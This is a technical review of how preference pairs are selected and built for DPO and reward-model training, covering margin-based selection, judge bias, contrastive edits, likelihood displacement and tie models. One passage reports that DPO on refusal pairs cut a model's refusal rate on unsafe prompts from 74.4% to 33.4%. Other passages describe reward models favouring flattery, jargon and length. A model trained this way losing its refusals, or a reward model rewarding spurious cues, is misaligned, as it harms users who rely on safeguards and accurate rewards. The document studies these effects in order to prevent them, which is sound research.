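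Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested active selection during online DPO, in which the model being trained keeps writing new answers for comparison. For models of up to 7 billion parameters, they found no consistent advantage over random pairs, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. Their method picks prompts on which the model is uncertain and then pairs with a large model margin, so it does not test near-ties directly. Still, anyone who proposes an elaborate selection rule has to show that it improves results enough to justify the extra computing time.

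### Selection by a small DPO margin

Another approach selects from comparisons that already have labels, which reduces the amount of training but not the amount of annotation. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) use a language model that has already been through DPO solely to select data. They compute its margin on every pair in a dataset, keep the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins, and train other models on those pairs. The "implicit reward gap" of the title is this model margin.

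They argue that, among the pairs a model orders correctly, those with a margin near zero have the largest gradient weight. This is true of the model whose margin they measure, but the model they then train with DPO gives every pair the same weight at first. The argument carries over only if pairs that are hard for one model are also hard for another. Some evidence supports this, since reward models were of similar quality whichever of three models selected the pairs.

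Qi and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model and ran DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. People chose the preferred answers in SHP, and automated systems chose them in the other three datasets. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better answer, and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, all in percent.

| Dataset (pairs) | RewardBench: small margin, 10% | Random, 10% | All pairs | AlpacaEval 2: small margin, 10% | Random, 10% | All pairs |
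|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (385,000) | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork (77,000) | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback (61,000) | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow (100,000) | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

The small-margin pairs beat a random tenth of the data in every comparison. Qi and colleagues also tried three other ways to choose a tenth: selecting text that is hard to compress, selecting pairs that differ as much as possible from those already chosen, and using Selective DPO, the method from Gao and colleagues that favours easy pairs. With DPO, the small-margin pairs beat all three on every dataset. With reward models, they beat all three on three of the four datasets, but the compression method did better on RLHFlow. Selective DPO was at a disadvantage because it kept only a tenth of the data here, while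 Gao and colleagues kept half in their main experiments.

The comparison with the full datasets is less impressive than it looks. Across raw and length-controlled win rates on all four datasets, DPO on the small-margin pairs beat DPO on all pairs in seven of eight cases, but DPO on random pairs also did so in four. Some of the benefit therefore comes from training on less data. For reward models, the paper claims that small-margin pairs surpass the full set in over 67.5% of cases, but its table shows this for only 11 of 20 scores (55%), counting the totals. On every dataset, the small-margin reward models were worse at judging reasoning than those trained on all pairs. On Skywork, they scored 61.4, compared with 83.5 for all pairs and 63.4 for random pairs.

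It is also unclear how many of the selected pairs are close calls. The ranking uses the sign of the margin as well as its size, so it starts with pairs where the selecting model scores the *rejected* answer well above the preferred one. Some of these pairs will be instructive exceptions, and others will be mislabelled. On SHP, the lowest 5% of margins gave a RewardBench score of 62.8, compared with 70.6 for the lowest 10%. Mislabelled pairs among the lowest margins could explain the drop, though halving the data may also have lowered the score. Even pairs with margins near zero may not be near-ties, because the model's margin is not the same as the difference in quality.

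### What a single label can teach about an even pair

Critics of close calls object that one binary label on a 50/50 pair, such as A and C, is random and so gives almost no information about which way to update the model.

The label can be useful without settling that pair, because many such labels together can be used to estimate the weights. Suppose a developer does not know whether annotators care more about caution, with weights $(1.5, 0.5)$, or about brevity, with $(0.5, 1.5)$. The first possibility gives A an 88% chance of beating C and the second a 12% chance, so a single vote for A multiplies the odds of the first over the second by about seven. A vote for the firmer of the near-duplicates would multiply them by only 1.05. If the weights are in fact equal, 100 labels on trade-offs like this one, which can come from 100 different prompts, will split roughly evenly and put the difference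 between the weights near zero, with a standard error of 0.1. Estimating the weight on caution as precisely from near-duplicates would take about 40,000 labels.

This reply holds only if the dataset contains many trade-offs of the same sort and each choice reflects the features. Some annotators will guess when a trade-off is hard to weigh. If they guess half of the time, the information in the trade-off falls to a quarter, from 2 to 0.5, but the formula does not reflect this loss because $p$ is still 0.5. The critics have in mind a small set of even pairs with one label each, used for DPO, and they are right about that case.

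A predicted preference near 50% can also have two causes, which call for different remedies. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, separates a model's lack of knowledge from the irreducible randomness of labels. A reward model may predict 50% for A against C because it has seen few caveats, and further labels will correct that. It may also predict 50% because it has learned that annotators are split. A rule that selects by $\hat p$ alone will then keep requesting labels for the same pair, while the version of D-optimality that counts earlier labels will move on to other pairs. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classification in general, suggests that where randomness dominates, measuring more about each case may reduce uncertainty more than further labels would. For A and C, that could mean recording whether the user asked for a short answer.

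### How selection can concentrate a judge's biases

A different problem arises when a language model is the judge, because errors that cancel out over a representative set of comparisons may stop cancelling when a selection rule changes the mix. Suppose the judge puts longer answers' chance of winning 10 percentage points too high on casual questions and 10 points too low on technical ones. If the two types of question are equally common, the average error is zero, and a reward model trained on the judge's labels learns no false preference about length. If the selection rule rates casual questions as more uncertain and draws 80% of its pairs from them, the average error becomes $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 10 = 6$ points in favour of longer answers.

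*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states this in general form. Let $\delta$ be the judge's probability of preferring the first answer minus the human probability, and $v$ the feature difference as before. The pull on the reward weights is the average of $\delta v$ over the pairs in the dataset. Checking a judge against human choices on a reference sample constrains its errors only for that sample's mix of pairs, and active selection changes that mix by design.

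They respond by building the bias into the selection rule. Human choices still follow $\sigma(\theta^\top v)$, while the judge's follow $\sigma(\theta^\top v + a^\top u)$, where $u$ describes features that may sway the judge and $a$ is the strength of their influence. With $A$ for the information about the human weights $\theta$, $D$ for the information about the bias $a$, and $C$ for their overlap, the useful information is

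$$I_{\text{eff}} = A - C D^{-1} C^\top$$

The subtracted term is large when a change in the human weights and a change in the judge's bias would affect the labels in nearly the same way. Pairs that create this overlap are less valuable, no matter how uncertain their outcome is. The rule also gives more weight to errors that would change which answers a trained model prefers.

Du and colleagues tested the rule on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between models' answers. They used labels from 17 language-model judges and 32 to 512 human labels. They measured regret, the loss from following the learned reward instead of a reference reward fitted to human choices.

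| Selection rule | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on new human choices |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, no new labels | 8.86 | 57.8% |
| Pairs nearest 50/50 | 13.42 | 57.1% |
| Random pairs | 4.88 | 58.2% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.2% |
| Adjusted for judge bias | 1.99 | 58.3% |

Choosing the pairs nearest to 50/50 made the reward model worse than adding no new labels, while ordinary D-optimal selection halved the regret of random selection. The experiment does not isolate the cause, but the result would be consistent with many of the even pairs being near-duplicates. The bias-adjusted rule reduced regret by a further 19%. All the rules used the same statistical model to separate the judge's bias from human preferences, so the table does not show how D-optimal selection performs when a developer uses a biased judge's labels without correcting for the bias. The differences in accuracy are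 tiny, and random pairs did as well as D-optimal ones on that measure.

The adjustment depends on knowing which features sway the judge, and Du and colleagues learned these from 8,575 earlier comparisons that had both human and judge labels. In a simulation where the method had too little of this data, it did worse than the same design without the adjustment.

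## The case for changing one thing at a time

Suppose a developer has collected thousands of pairs, and in every one the chosen answer has the right facts, runs longer, uses full sentences and ends with a caveat. Selecting pairs by the size of the gap between the answers won't show which of the four properties led annotators to prefer the chosen one, because no pair separates these properties. This is the credit-assignment problem, and it is why some people care more about which properties differ within a pair than about how large the gap is.

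Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of four features (name, length, sentences and caveat), each scored 0 or 1. Subtracting B's features from A's gives $v = (1,1,1,1)$. Each label changes the weights by $(z-p)v$, which is the same amount for all four, so weights that start equal stay equal. If training stops when the predicted gap between A and B reaches 4, every weight is 1. A hypothetical answer E copies A's wording but names Zuma. Compared with C, which is just "Ramaphosa", E loses one point for the name but gains three for length, sentences and caveat, so it scores two points higher.

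| Training pairs | Feature difference | Learned weights | Predicted chance that C beats E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B (confounded) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 12% |
| C over B, or A over E (controlled) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 0) | 98% |

More pairs like A and B would not help, because they would all have the same four differences. The controlled pairs provide no information about caveats, so a developer who cares about them needs a separate comparison of A with C.

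Changing one property and copying everything else controls for all other differences between two answers, including those nobody has listed. The developer could instead vary all the properties independently, so that the longer answer sometimes loses. With two known features this is more efficient, because comparisons with differences $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ carry twice as much information about each weight as $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ do, if the outcomes are equally uncertain. But the developer has to know which features to vary, and two models' answers differ in many ways that nobody has identified.

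### Spurious differences in existing data

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for such confounds in 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a dataset that many open reward models train on. When only one answer in a pair used list formatting, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose that answer 54.4% of the time.

To test how models respond to these patterns, the researchers had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery of the user or vagueness. They then had it rewrite each result to undo the exaggeration, and compared the two rewrites. If they had used the original answer instead of the second rewrite, only one answer in each pair would have been edited, and the editing itself would have been a spurious difference. Three people judged each pair,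 and there were 100 pairs for each feature.

Reward models and language-model judges conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For reward models, the conflict rate was over 50% on jargon and vagueness but about 15% on lists, because people often liked the lists too. Whether a difference is spurious therefore depends on what users want, and users disagree about length and format.

To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned the reward models on additional pairs in which the exaggerated answer was rejected. Conflicts with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, so most of them remained. The average difference between how often models and people chose the exaggerated answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and the overall RewardBench score held up.

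### Contrastive revision

Instead of correcting a confounded dataset afterwards, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, proposed to create each pair by editing. Their method, CLAIR (contrastive learning from AI revisions), works as follows:

1. The model in training, here Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answers a prompt. Its answer becomes the rejected one.
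2. A stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, reasons about what to improve and then revises the answer as little as possible. The prompt asks for a clearer, more correct and more engaging answer and for a copy of everything that needs no correction.
3. A filter discards revisions that ignore the required format or change the length too much.
4. The revision becomes the chosen answer.

Having GPT-4 Turbo revise Llama's answers turned 32,000 prompts into about 29,000 pairs. In one example from the paper, Llama wrote that two of the five restaurants in a table were in Paris, and GPT-4 Turbo corrected the number to three. GPT-4 Turbo also made the answer longer and praised Paris as a culinary capital, so even this pair differs in more than one way.

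The team built three other datasets from the same prompts. The table gives the average word overlap between the two answers and the gain on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. APO-zero, the team's alternative to DPO, explicitly trains the model to give the chosen answer a higher probability.

| Dataset | Chosen and rejected answer | Overlap | Gain with DPO (June / August version) | Gain with APO-zero (June / August version) |
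|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | GPT-4 Turbo's revision over Llama's original | 43% | +0.6 / +5.1 | +7.7 / +6.0 |
| On-policy judge | Better over worse of two Llama answers | 39% | +4.0 / +5.2 | +4.7 / +5.4 |
| Off-policy judge | Better over worse of two other models' answers | 18% | +1.1 / +4.3 | +0.8 / +4.7 |
| Stronger preferred | GPT-4 Turbo's own answer over Llama's | 24% | −5.0 / −3.1 | −1.7 / −4.9 |

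The best evidence for controlling how the two answers differ comes from comparing CLAIR with the stronger-preferred data. In both, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answer and Llama wrote the rejected one, but GPT-4 Turbo started from Llama's text only in CLAIR. CLAIR did better in all four comparisons, by 5.6 to 10.8 points.

CLAIR's advantage over judging two of Llama's own answers is much less certain. With DPO, CLAIR came third on the June version of the benchmark and second on the August version. With APO-zero, it led by 3.0 points on one version and 0.6 on the other. Each figure is also the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen by their score on the benchmark itself, which inflates the results of runs whose scores fluctuate a lot. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, the best on-policy run gained more than the best CLAIR run, 7.6 points against 5.1.

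### Counterfactual augmentation for reward models

In CLAIR the edited answer always wins, so a model can lower its loss by learning to recognise GPT-4 Turbo's style. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, avoid this by making some edits that improve an answer and others that worsen it. Their method, Crome, adds synthetic pairs to an ordinary preference dataset.

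A language model first lists the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one of these attributes, while trying to keep everything else the same. Each rewritten version is paired with its original, and the version that is better on that attribute is preferred. These pairs are counterfactual because the rewritten version approximates what the answer would have been if only that attribute had been different.

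Crome also reuses pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them as ties. If the question is how to boil an egg, A and B are equally useless, and A should earn nothing for being longer. For these pairs the loss is

$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two rewards. The loss is lowest at $\Delta = 0$, so training removes any reward for differences that have nothing to do with the question. Nobody has to list the spurious features in advance. Before training, the researchers keep only the synthetic pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure, so Crome also borrows from the case for close calls.

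They trained Bradley-Terry reward models based on Gemma 2 9B and compared Crome with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons to reduce spurious cues. The figures are percentage accuracies on RewardBench.

| Reward model | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.1 | 97.3 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| RRM | 83.5 | 97.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 |
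| Crome | 85.5 | 96.3 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 |

Most of Crome's gain over RRM comes from safety. Crome did worse than RRM on hard chat comparisons here, and did worse on that category in three of the six combinations of three base models and two types of reward model. reWordBench tests the effect of spurious differences more directly by altering answers without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. With the same base model but a pairwise judge in place of the Bradley-Terry model, Crome was more accurate than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration.

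The tied pairs contributed to this result along with the counterfactual pairs. A version without any tied pairs was less robust than every version that had some, which suggests that a reward model needs examples of differences that should not affect the reward, as well as differences that should. Crome also relies on a language model to decide which attributes matter, so any mistake in that decision carries over into the labels.

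### Controls that need no rewriting

Having the same model write both answers can reduce spurious differences. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on pairs from various sources and measured its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, which was 14.2% before training.

| Source of the two answers | Label | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Reward model | 22.8% |
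| Gemma 2 9B | Reward model | 24.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Reward model | 19.4% |
| One from Gemma, one from Mistral | Reward model | 20.0% |
| One from Gemma, one from Mistral | Gemma always wins | 10.3% |

Because Gemma's answers were always preferred, the trained model also learned Gemma's style. For instance, Gemma used more emojis than Mistral, and the trained model's answers reflected this. Geng and colleagues also always preferred the larger model's answers, yet their pairs worked well, possibly because both models came from the Qwen 2.5 family and probably wrote in a similar style.

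The comparison favours single-source datasets in one respect, because the researchers drew five answers per prompt for them and paired the best with the worst, but drew only one answer from each model for the mixed pairs. However, the Gemma-only pairs trained the model better than the mixed pairs with reward-model labels, even though their average reward gap was narrower.

Similarity is not enough by itself. Huang and Goyal rate a pair by how much reward difference it offers for the amount of change:

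$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_w - r_l) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected answers, $e$ is the number of token edits between them, and $p$ is the difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. Selecting Llama-2-7B's pairs by this ratio raised its win rate from 12.6% to 22.4%. Dropping the reward difference from the formula and taking the most similar pairs raised it to only 14.8%. The near-duplicates in the last section had the same weakness.

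Length and format are easier to control when answers have a fixed structure. *AudioLens* (2026) describes training a model to sort speech recordings into groups. A wrong grouping is used as the rejected answer only if a program can read it and every recording is assigned exactly once, so that the model learns about grouping instead of formatting. *PVminerLLM2* (2026), on extracting patients' statements into labelled records, creates rejected answers by swapping one label, deleting one entry or adding a false one, without changing the record's format. For free text, developers have to rely on instructions. A prompt template in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) tells a language model to improve one named attribute and change nothing else in the answer. The model may not comply, so developers should still compare lengths and formats afterwards.

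Answers also differ in their position on the annotator's screen, which has nothing to do with quality. Suppose annotators favour the first answer by half a point of reward. If GPT-4's answer always comes first, it wins 62% of evenly matched pairs, and the reward model learns to favour GPT-4's style. Randomizing the order turns this consistent bias into noise that averages out, though annotators still favour the first answer.

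Some prompts do not produce answers that annotators can tell apart. Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Compare without Despair*, found that when raters judged five pairs of summaries of the same news article, each pair from the same two models, they picked the same model only 46% of the time. Their measure of separability takes several answers from each model and computes

$$\delta = \max(S_{AA}, S_{BB}) - S_{AB}$$

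where $S_{AA}$ and $S_{BB}$ are the average similarities among each model's own answers and $S_{AB}$ is the average similarity between the two models' answers. If one model's answers resemble each other at 0.9, the other's at 0.7, and answers across models at 0.4, separability is 0.5. It drops to 0.02 if both models resemble themselves at 0.9 and each other at 0.88. Raters were more consistent on prompts with high separability.

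Ghosh and colleagues designed the measure to evaluate models, not to choose training data, and it can conflict with the aim of changing only one thing. Two models may be easy to tell apart only because one of them uses emojis. A and E share nearly all their words, but a reader who knows the president's name will tell them apart immediately. The result depends on the similarity function. For this prompt, comparing the names in each answer would work better than counting shared words.

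### Likelihood displacement

The main criticism of controlled pairs is that DPO can work badly when the two answers are similar. Its loss can fall while both answers become less probable. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen answer's probability. The displacement is benign if the probability moves to equally good answers, such as a paraphrase, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

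"Unintentional Unalignment" (Razin et al., 2024) reports that preference training can shift probability from the preferred answer to one with the opposite meaning, even with a single prompt and one-word answers. When the small model OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

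The cause lies in how a language model computes probabilities. It turns the text so far into a vector $h$, the hidden state, and has a fixed-length vector $W_z$ for every possible next word $z$ (strictly, every token). The word's raw score is the inner product $\langle W_z, h\rangle$, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. To raise "No" relative to "Never", training moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$. This changes every other word's score by an amount proportional to

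$$\langle W_z,\; W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}\rangle$$

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that the vectors have one dimension running from negative to positive, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1, and that they stay fixed. The difference between "No" and "Never" is then +1, so training moves $h$ in the positive direction:

| Word | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
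|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | −2 | 1% |
| No | 60% | −1 | 21% |
| Yes | 30% | +1 | 78% |

"No" is now 16 times as likely as "Never", up from 6 times, so the loss has fallen as intended. The subtraction cancels what "No" and "Never" have in common and leaves only the contrast between them, which "Yes" fits better than "No" does.

With longer answers, the hidden states along the way matter too. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the hidden states over the chosen and rejected answers. Razin and colleagues derive a score, CHES, that predicts how badly a pair will displace probability:

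$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" tests a score meant to predict when training will make a pair's chosen answer less probable, by training models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback. The higher a group's score, the more probability its chosen answers lost, and in the lowest-scoring groups the chosen answers gained probability. The number of edits between the two answers, which earlier work had blamed for this loss, did not predict it. This may be because an edit that barely changes the model's hidden states gives a score near zero, whereas a much longer rejected answer usually gives a large positive one. The evidence therefore does not show that lightly edited pairs are especially dangerous, but it doesn't rule that out, since UltraFeedback's answers come from different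 models and few of its pairs are likely to be as close as a deliberate edit.

A close edit could do harm in another way. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that one training step in favour of an answer also raised the probability of its paraphrases. Lowering the probability of E could likewise lower that of A, which is nearly identical.

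In the most worrying result, Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to prefer refusals, using two answers it had written to each of a set of unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals and a reward model had picked the winner, so these pairs were closer to near-ties than to controlled comparisons. Pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer mostly had lower scores, and training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores (after adjusting for length) prevented the drop. This supports the view that a controlled pair should differ in the property the developer wants to teach.

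Later papers agree that displacement is common but disagree about its cause. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several studies attribute it to similar answers but measure similarity in different ways. It adds that the harm tends to appear in mathematics and reasoning, where only a few answers are correct. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes much of the loss to a few outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply. According to *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), the freed probability can concentrate on outputs that already had high probability.

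### Anchored objectives

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues responded by changing the loss. Write $r_w$ and $r_l$ now for $\beta$ times the change in log-probability of the chosen and rejected answers since training began, so that the model margin is $r_w - r_l$. DPO looks only at this difference. Anchored preference optimization (APO) also sets a direction for the individual terms:

$$L_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l), \qquad L_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

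APO-zero pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. It therefore distinguishes between the two earlier cases, which DPO treats alike because both have a margin of 0.8. Its loss is −0.195 if A gains 2 points of log-probability and B loses 6, and −0.181 if A loses 2 and B loses 10, so it favours the first case.

APO-down lowers the model's probability of producing either answer, and lowers it more for the rejected one. It suits data whose chosen answers are worse than what the model already writes, such as the off-policy pairs above. In about 80% of those pairs, the chosen answer came from a model weaker than Llama. The chosen answers in the CLAIR pairs come from a stronger model, and training on them with APO-down lowered Llama's scores on both versions of MixEval-Hard.

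In the CLAIR table, APO-zero beat DPO by 7.1 points on the June questions, which fits the idea that edited pairs need an anchor. The gap was only 0.9 points on the August questions, so the need may be smaller than the June result suggests. *ACPO* (2026) applies a similar asymmetry to models that process images and text. With its method, the chosen answer's reward stayed fairly steady during training, while under DPO it rose briefly and then declined.

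Other remedies add a term to DPO's loss to train the model to imitate the chosen answer, or they filter the data by CHES. In the refusal experiment, filtering raised the refusal rate more than the extra term did. But *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports that its own method, which keeps the difficult pairs and trains on them differently, beat both remedies when training a Llama 3 8B model on UltraFeedback.

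### Edited answers and the model's own outputs

An anchor doesn't help if the model would hardly ever write the edited answer. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that, before training, CLAIR's revisions had a low probability under Llama and the originals a high one. Training shifted the margin toward the revisions, but the original often remained the more probable of the two. *Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots* (2025) argues for using the model's own outputs because each word a model writes depends on the words before it, so training on its own answers changes its behaviour at points it actually reaches.

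Developers can often get a controlled pair without editing by sampling several answers from the model and choosing two that are similar in wording but different in quality. When Huang and Goyal selected pairs from the same five answers per prompt, choosing the pair with the highest value of their ratio instead of the widest reward gap raised Llama-3.2-1B's win rate from 22.8% to 24.8%. It made almost no difference for Llama-2-7B, perhaps because that model's answers were already much alike. Selection also can't add content that is missing from every sample. If all of a model's answers name Zuma, the developer needs an edit or another model's answer to teach it to name Ramaphosa.

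## The case for keeping ties as a third answer

However a developer selects pairs, annotators usually have to name a winner. Advocates of ties want to add a third option for when neither answer is better. Suppose an annotator finds A, which names Ramaphosa and advises checking recent sources, as useful as C, which only names him. If the form has only two options, the annotator has to pick one, and the dataset then contains a preference that the annotator does not have. A tie option lets the annotator report that the advice made no difference to them.

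Pairs like this occur in widely used datasets. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, give an example from UltraFeedback. Both answers describe Ninette de Valois as a ballet dancer, a choreographer and the founder of the Royal Ballet, and GPT-4 gave both a score of 8.5. A version of the dataset made for preference training still marks one of them as chosen. That answer ends with the line "Confidence: 95%", so a model trained on the pair may learn to prefer such lines for no good reason.

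### The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models

Statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties more than fifty years ago. In 1967, P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper started from the idea that judges cannot perceive very small differences. In their model, the annotator perceives the quality gap $g$ with a random error and names a winner only if the perceived gap is larger than a threshold $\alpha$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(g-\alpha), \qquad P(B \succ A) = \sigma(-g-\alpha)$$

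$$P(A \sim B) = (e^{2\alpha}-1)\,\sigma(g-\alpha)\,\sigma(-g-\alpha)$$

The second line gives the probability of a tie, which is one minus the two win probabilities. With a threshold of 1, two equally good answers tie 46% of the time and each wins 27% of the time. At the same threshold and a gap of 2, the better answer wins 73% of the time, loses 5% and ties 22%. With a threshold of zero, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

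Adding a threshold also changes the odds of winning. In the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 2 makes a win about 7 times as likely as a loss, but in the Rao-Kupper model with a threshold of 1 it makes a win 15 times as likely. Roger Davidson published an alternative in 1970 that keeps the Bradley-Terry odds. It makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities, which is the square root of their product:

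$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}+2\nu e^{-g/2}}, \qquad P(A \sim B) = 2\nu e^{-g/2}\,P(A \succ B)$$

The constant $\nu$ sets how common ties are. The table uses $\nu = 0.86$ so that both models give the same share of ties at a gap of zero.

| Gap | Rao-Kupper: win / tie / loss | Davidson: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% / 46% / 27% | 27% / 46% / 27% |
| 2 | 73% / 22% / 5% | 57% / 36% / 8% |
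| 4 | 95% / 4% / 1% | 80% / 19% / 1% |

As the gap in quality between two responses widens, ties become rare sooner in the Rao-Kupper model than in Davidson's. A developer can tell which model better fits a group of annotators by counting their ties on pairs with a known wide gap.

### What happens to the data without a tie option

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, calculated what a forced choice does to the data if annotators follow the Rao-Kupper model and pick at random whenever they would have declared a tie. Half of the ties become wins and half become losses. At a gap of 2 and a threshold of 1, the better answer then wins 84% of the time, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to these labels infers a gap of 1.67. In general, the inferred gap is

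$$\hat g = g + \log \frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)e^{-g}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-g}}, \qquad \theta = e^{\alpha}$$

With a threshold of 1, the gap never shrinks by more than 0.43. Narrow gaps shrink by the largest percentage, about 21%. The order of the answers does not change, so with enough labels a reward model would still rank them correctly.

Discarding the ties distorts the gap in the opposite direction. Under the Rao-Kupper model with a true gap of 2, the better answer wins 94% of the remaining comparisons, and fitting the Bradley-Terry model to them gives a gap of 2.74. Under Davidson's model the estimate would still be 2, because the odds of a win against a loss are the same as in the Bradley-Terry model. The table also gives the Fisher information about the gap per pair judged, assuming that the developer knows the threshold and allows for it.

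| What the developer does with ties | Bradley-Terry estimate of a gap of 2 | Information at gap 0 | Information at gap 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps them and uses the Rao-Kupper model | – | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Forces a choice | 1.67 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Discards them | 2.74 | 0.29 | 0.07 |

Forcing a choice loses nearly half of the information in both cases, because random choices can't be told apart from real ones. Discarding ties loses no information when the answers are exactly equal, since a tie then doesn't indicate which is better. At a gap of 2, it loses two thirds of the information, because a tie is evidence that the gap is not much larger than 2.

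These figures depend on annotators choosing at random when they see no difference. If they always settle ties between A and C by picking the longer answer, A, then A wins 73% of the time (its 27% plus all of the ties). A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these labels gives A a lead of one point, and collecting more labels will not correct it. But some annotators may perceive a slight difference, call it a tie when the form allows it, and choose correctly when it doesn't. In that case, a forced choice gives the developer information that a tie would have hidden.

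Without a tie option, it is hard to tell afterwards which pairs annotators would have called ties. Liu, Ge and Zhu suggest that many pairs in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset are ties, because the difference between the two answers' scores, averaged over ten reward models, is close to zero. In one of these pairs, the user wants help with a running routine, and both answers ask what kind the user has in mind. In another, the user asks about the themes of *Oliver Twist*, and one answer lists several themes while the other rambles about poverty. Many readers would find that choice easy, so an average difference near zero can also mean that the reward models score the pair poorly.

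### Training on ties with DPO

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, built both models into DPO by putting the model margin $m$ in place of the gap. With the Rao-Kupper model, the loss for a pair with a winner and the loss for a tied pair are

$$L_{\text{win}} = -\log \sigma(m-\alpha)$$

$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\log \sigma(m-\alpha) - \log \sigma(-m-\alpha) - \log(e^{2\alpha}-1)$$

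The tie loss is lowest at a margin of zero, so training on a tie pulls the margin towards zero. Davidson's formulas give a similar pair of losses. Chen and colleagues assumed that equally good answers tie half the time, which gives a threshold of about 1.1 for Rao-Kupper and $\nu = 1$ for Davidson. The next table shows the resulting gradient weights. A positive weight raises the margin and a negative one lowers it.

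| Model margin | Plain DPO | Rao-Kupper, win | Rao-Kupper, tie | Davidson, win | Davidson, tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.29 | −0.67 | 0.27 | −0.23 |

At the start of training, a tie between A and C has no effect on the model, whereas plain DPO pushes the model towards whichever answer the annotator picked. The tie starts to matter once training on other pairs has made the model favour A or C. For instance, if the model has learned to reward every caveat, the tie counteracts that tendency. The Rao-Kupper version also pushes harder than plain DPO on pairs with a winner, so comparing the two methods tests more than the treatment of ties.

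### Tied pairs in translation and summarization

For translation, Chen and colleagues had the language model BLOOMZ-mt-7b translate each sentence 32 times and scored the results with an automatic metric. The best and worst translations made a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores made a tied pair. Plain DPO treated the higher-scoring translation in each tied pair as chosen. For summarization, they trained a model with DPO on all of the existing summary pairs and counted the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt as a tie. This gave about 14,000 ties, or 15% of the data.

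They then trained with several values of $\beta$ and measured output quality and distance from the reference model. Plain DPO did worse with the tied pairs than without them at nearly every distance in Chinese-English translation, French-English translation and summarization. These experiments compare the same dataset with and without near-ties, a comparison that the case for clear differences lacked. They support leaving near-ties out of plain DPO.

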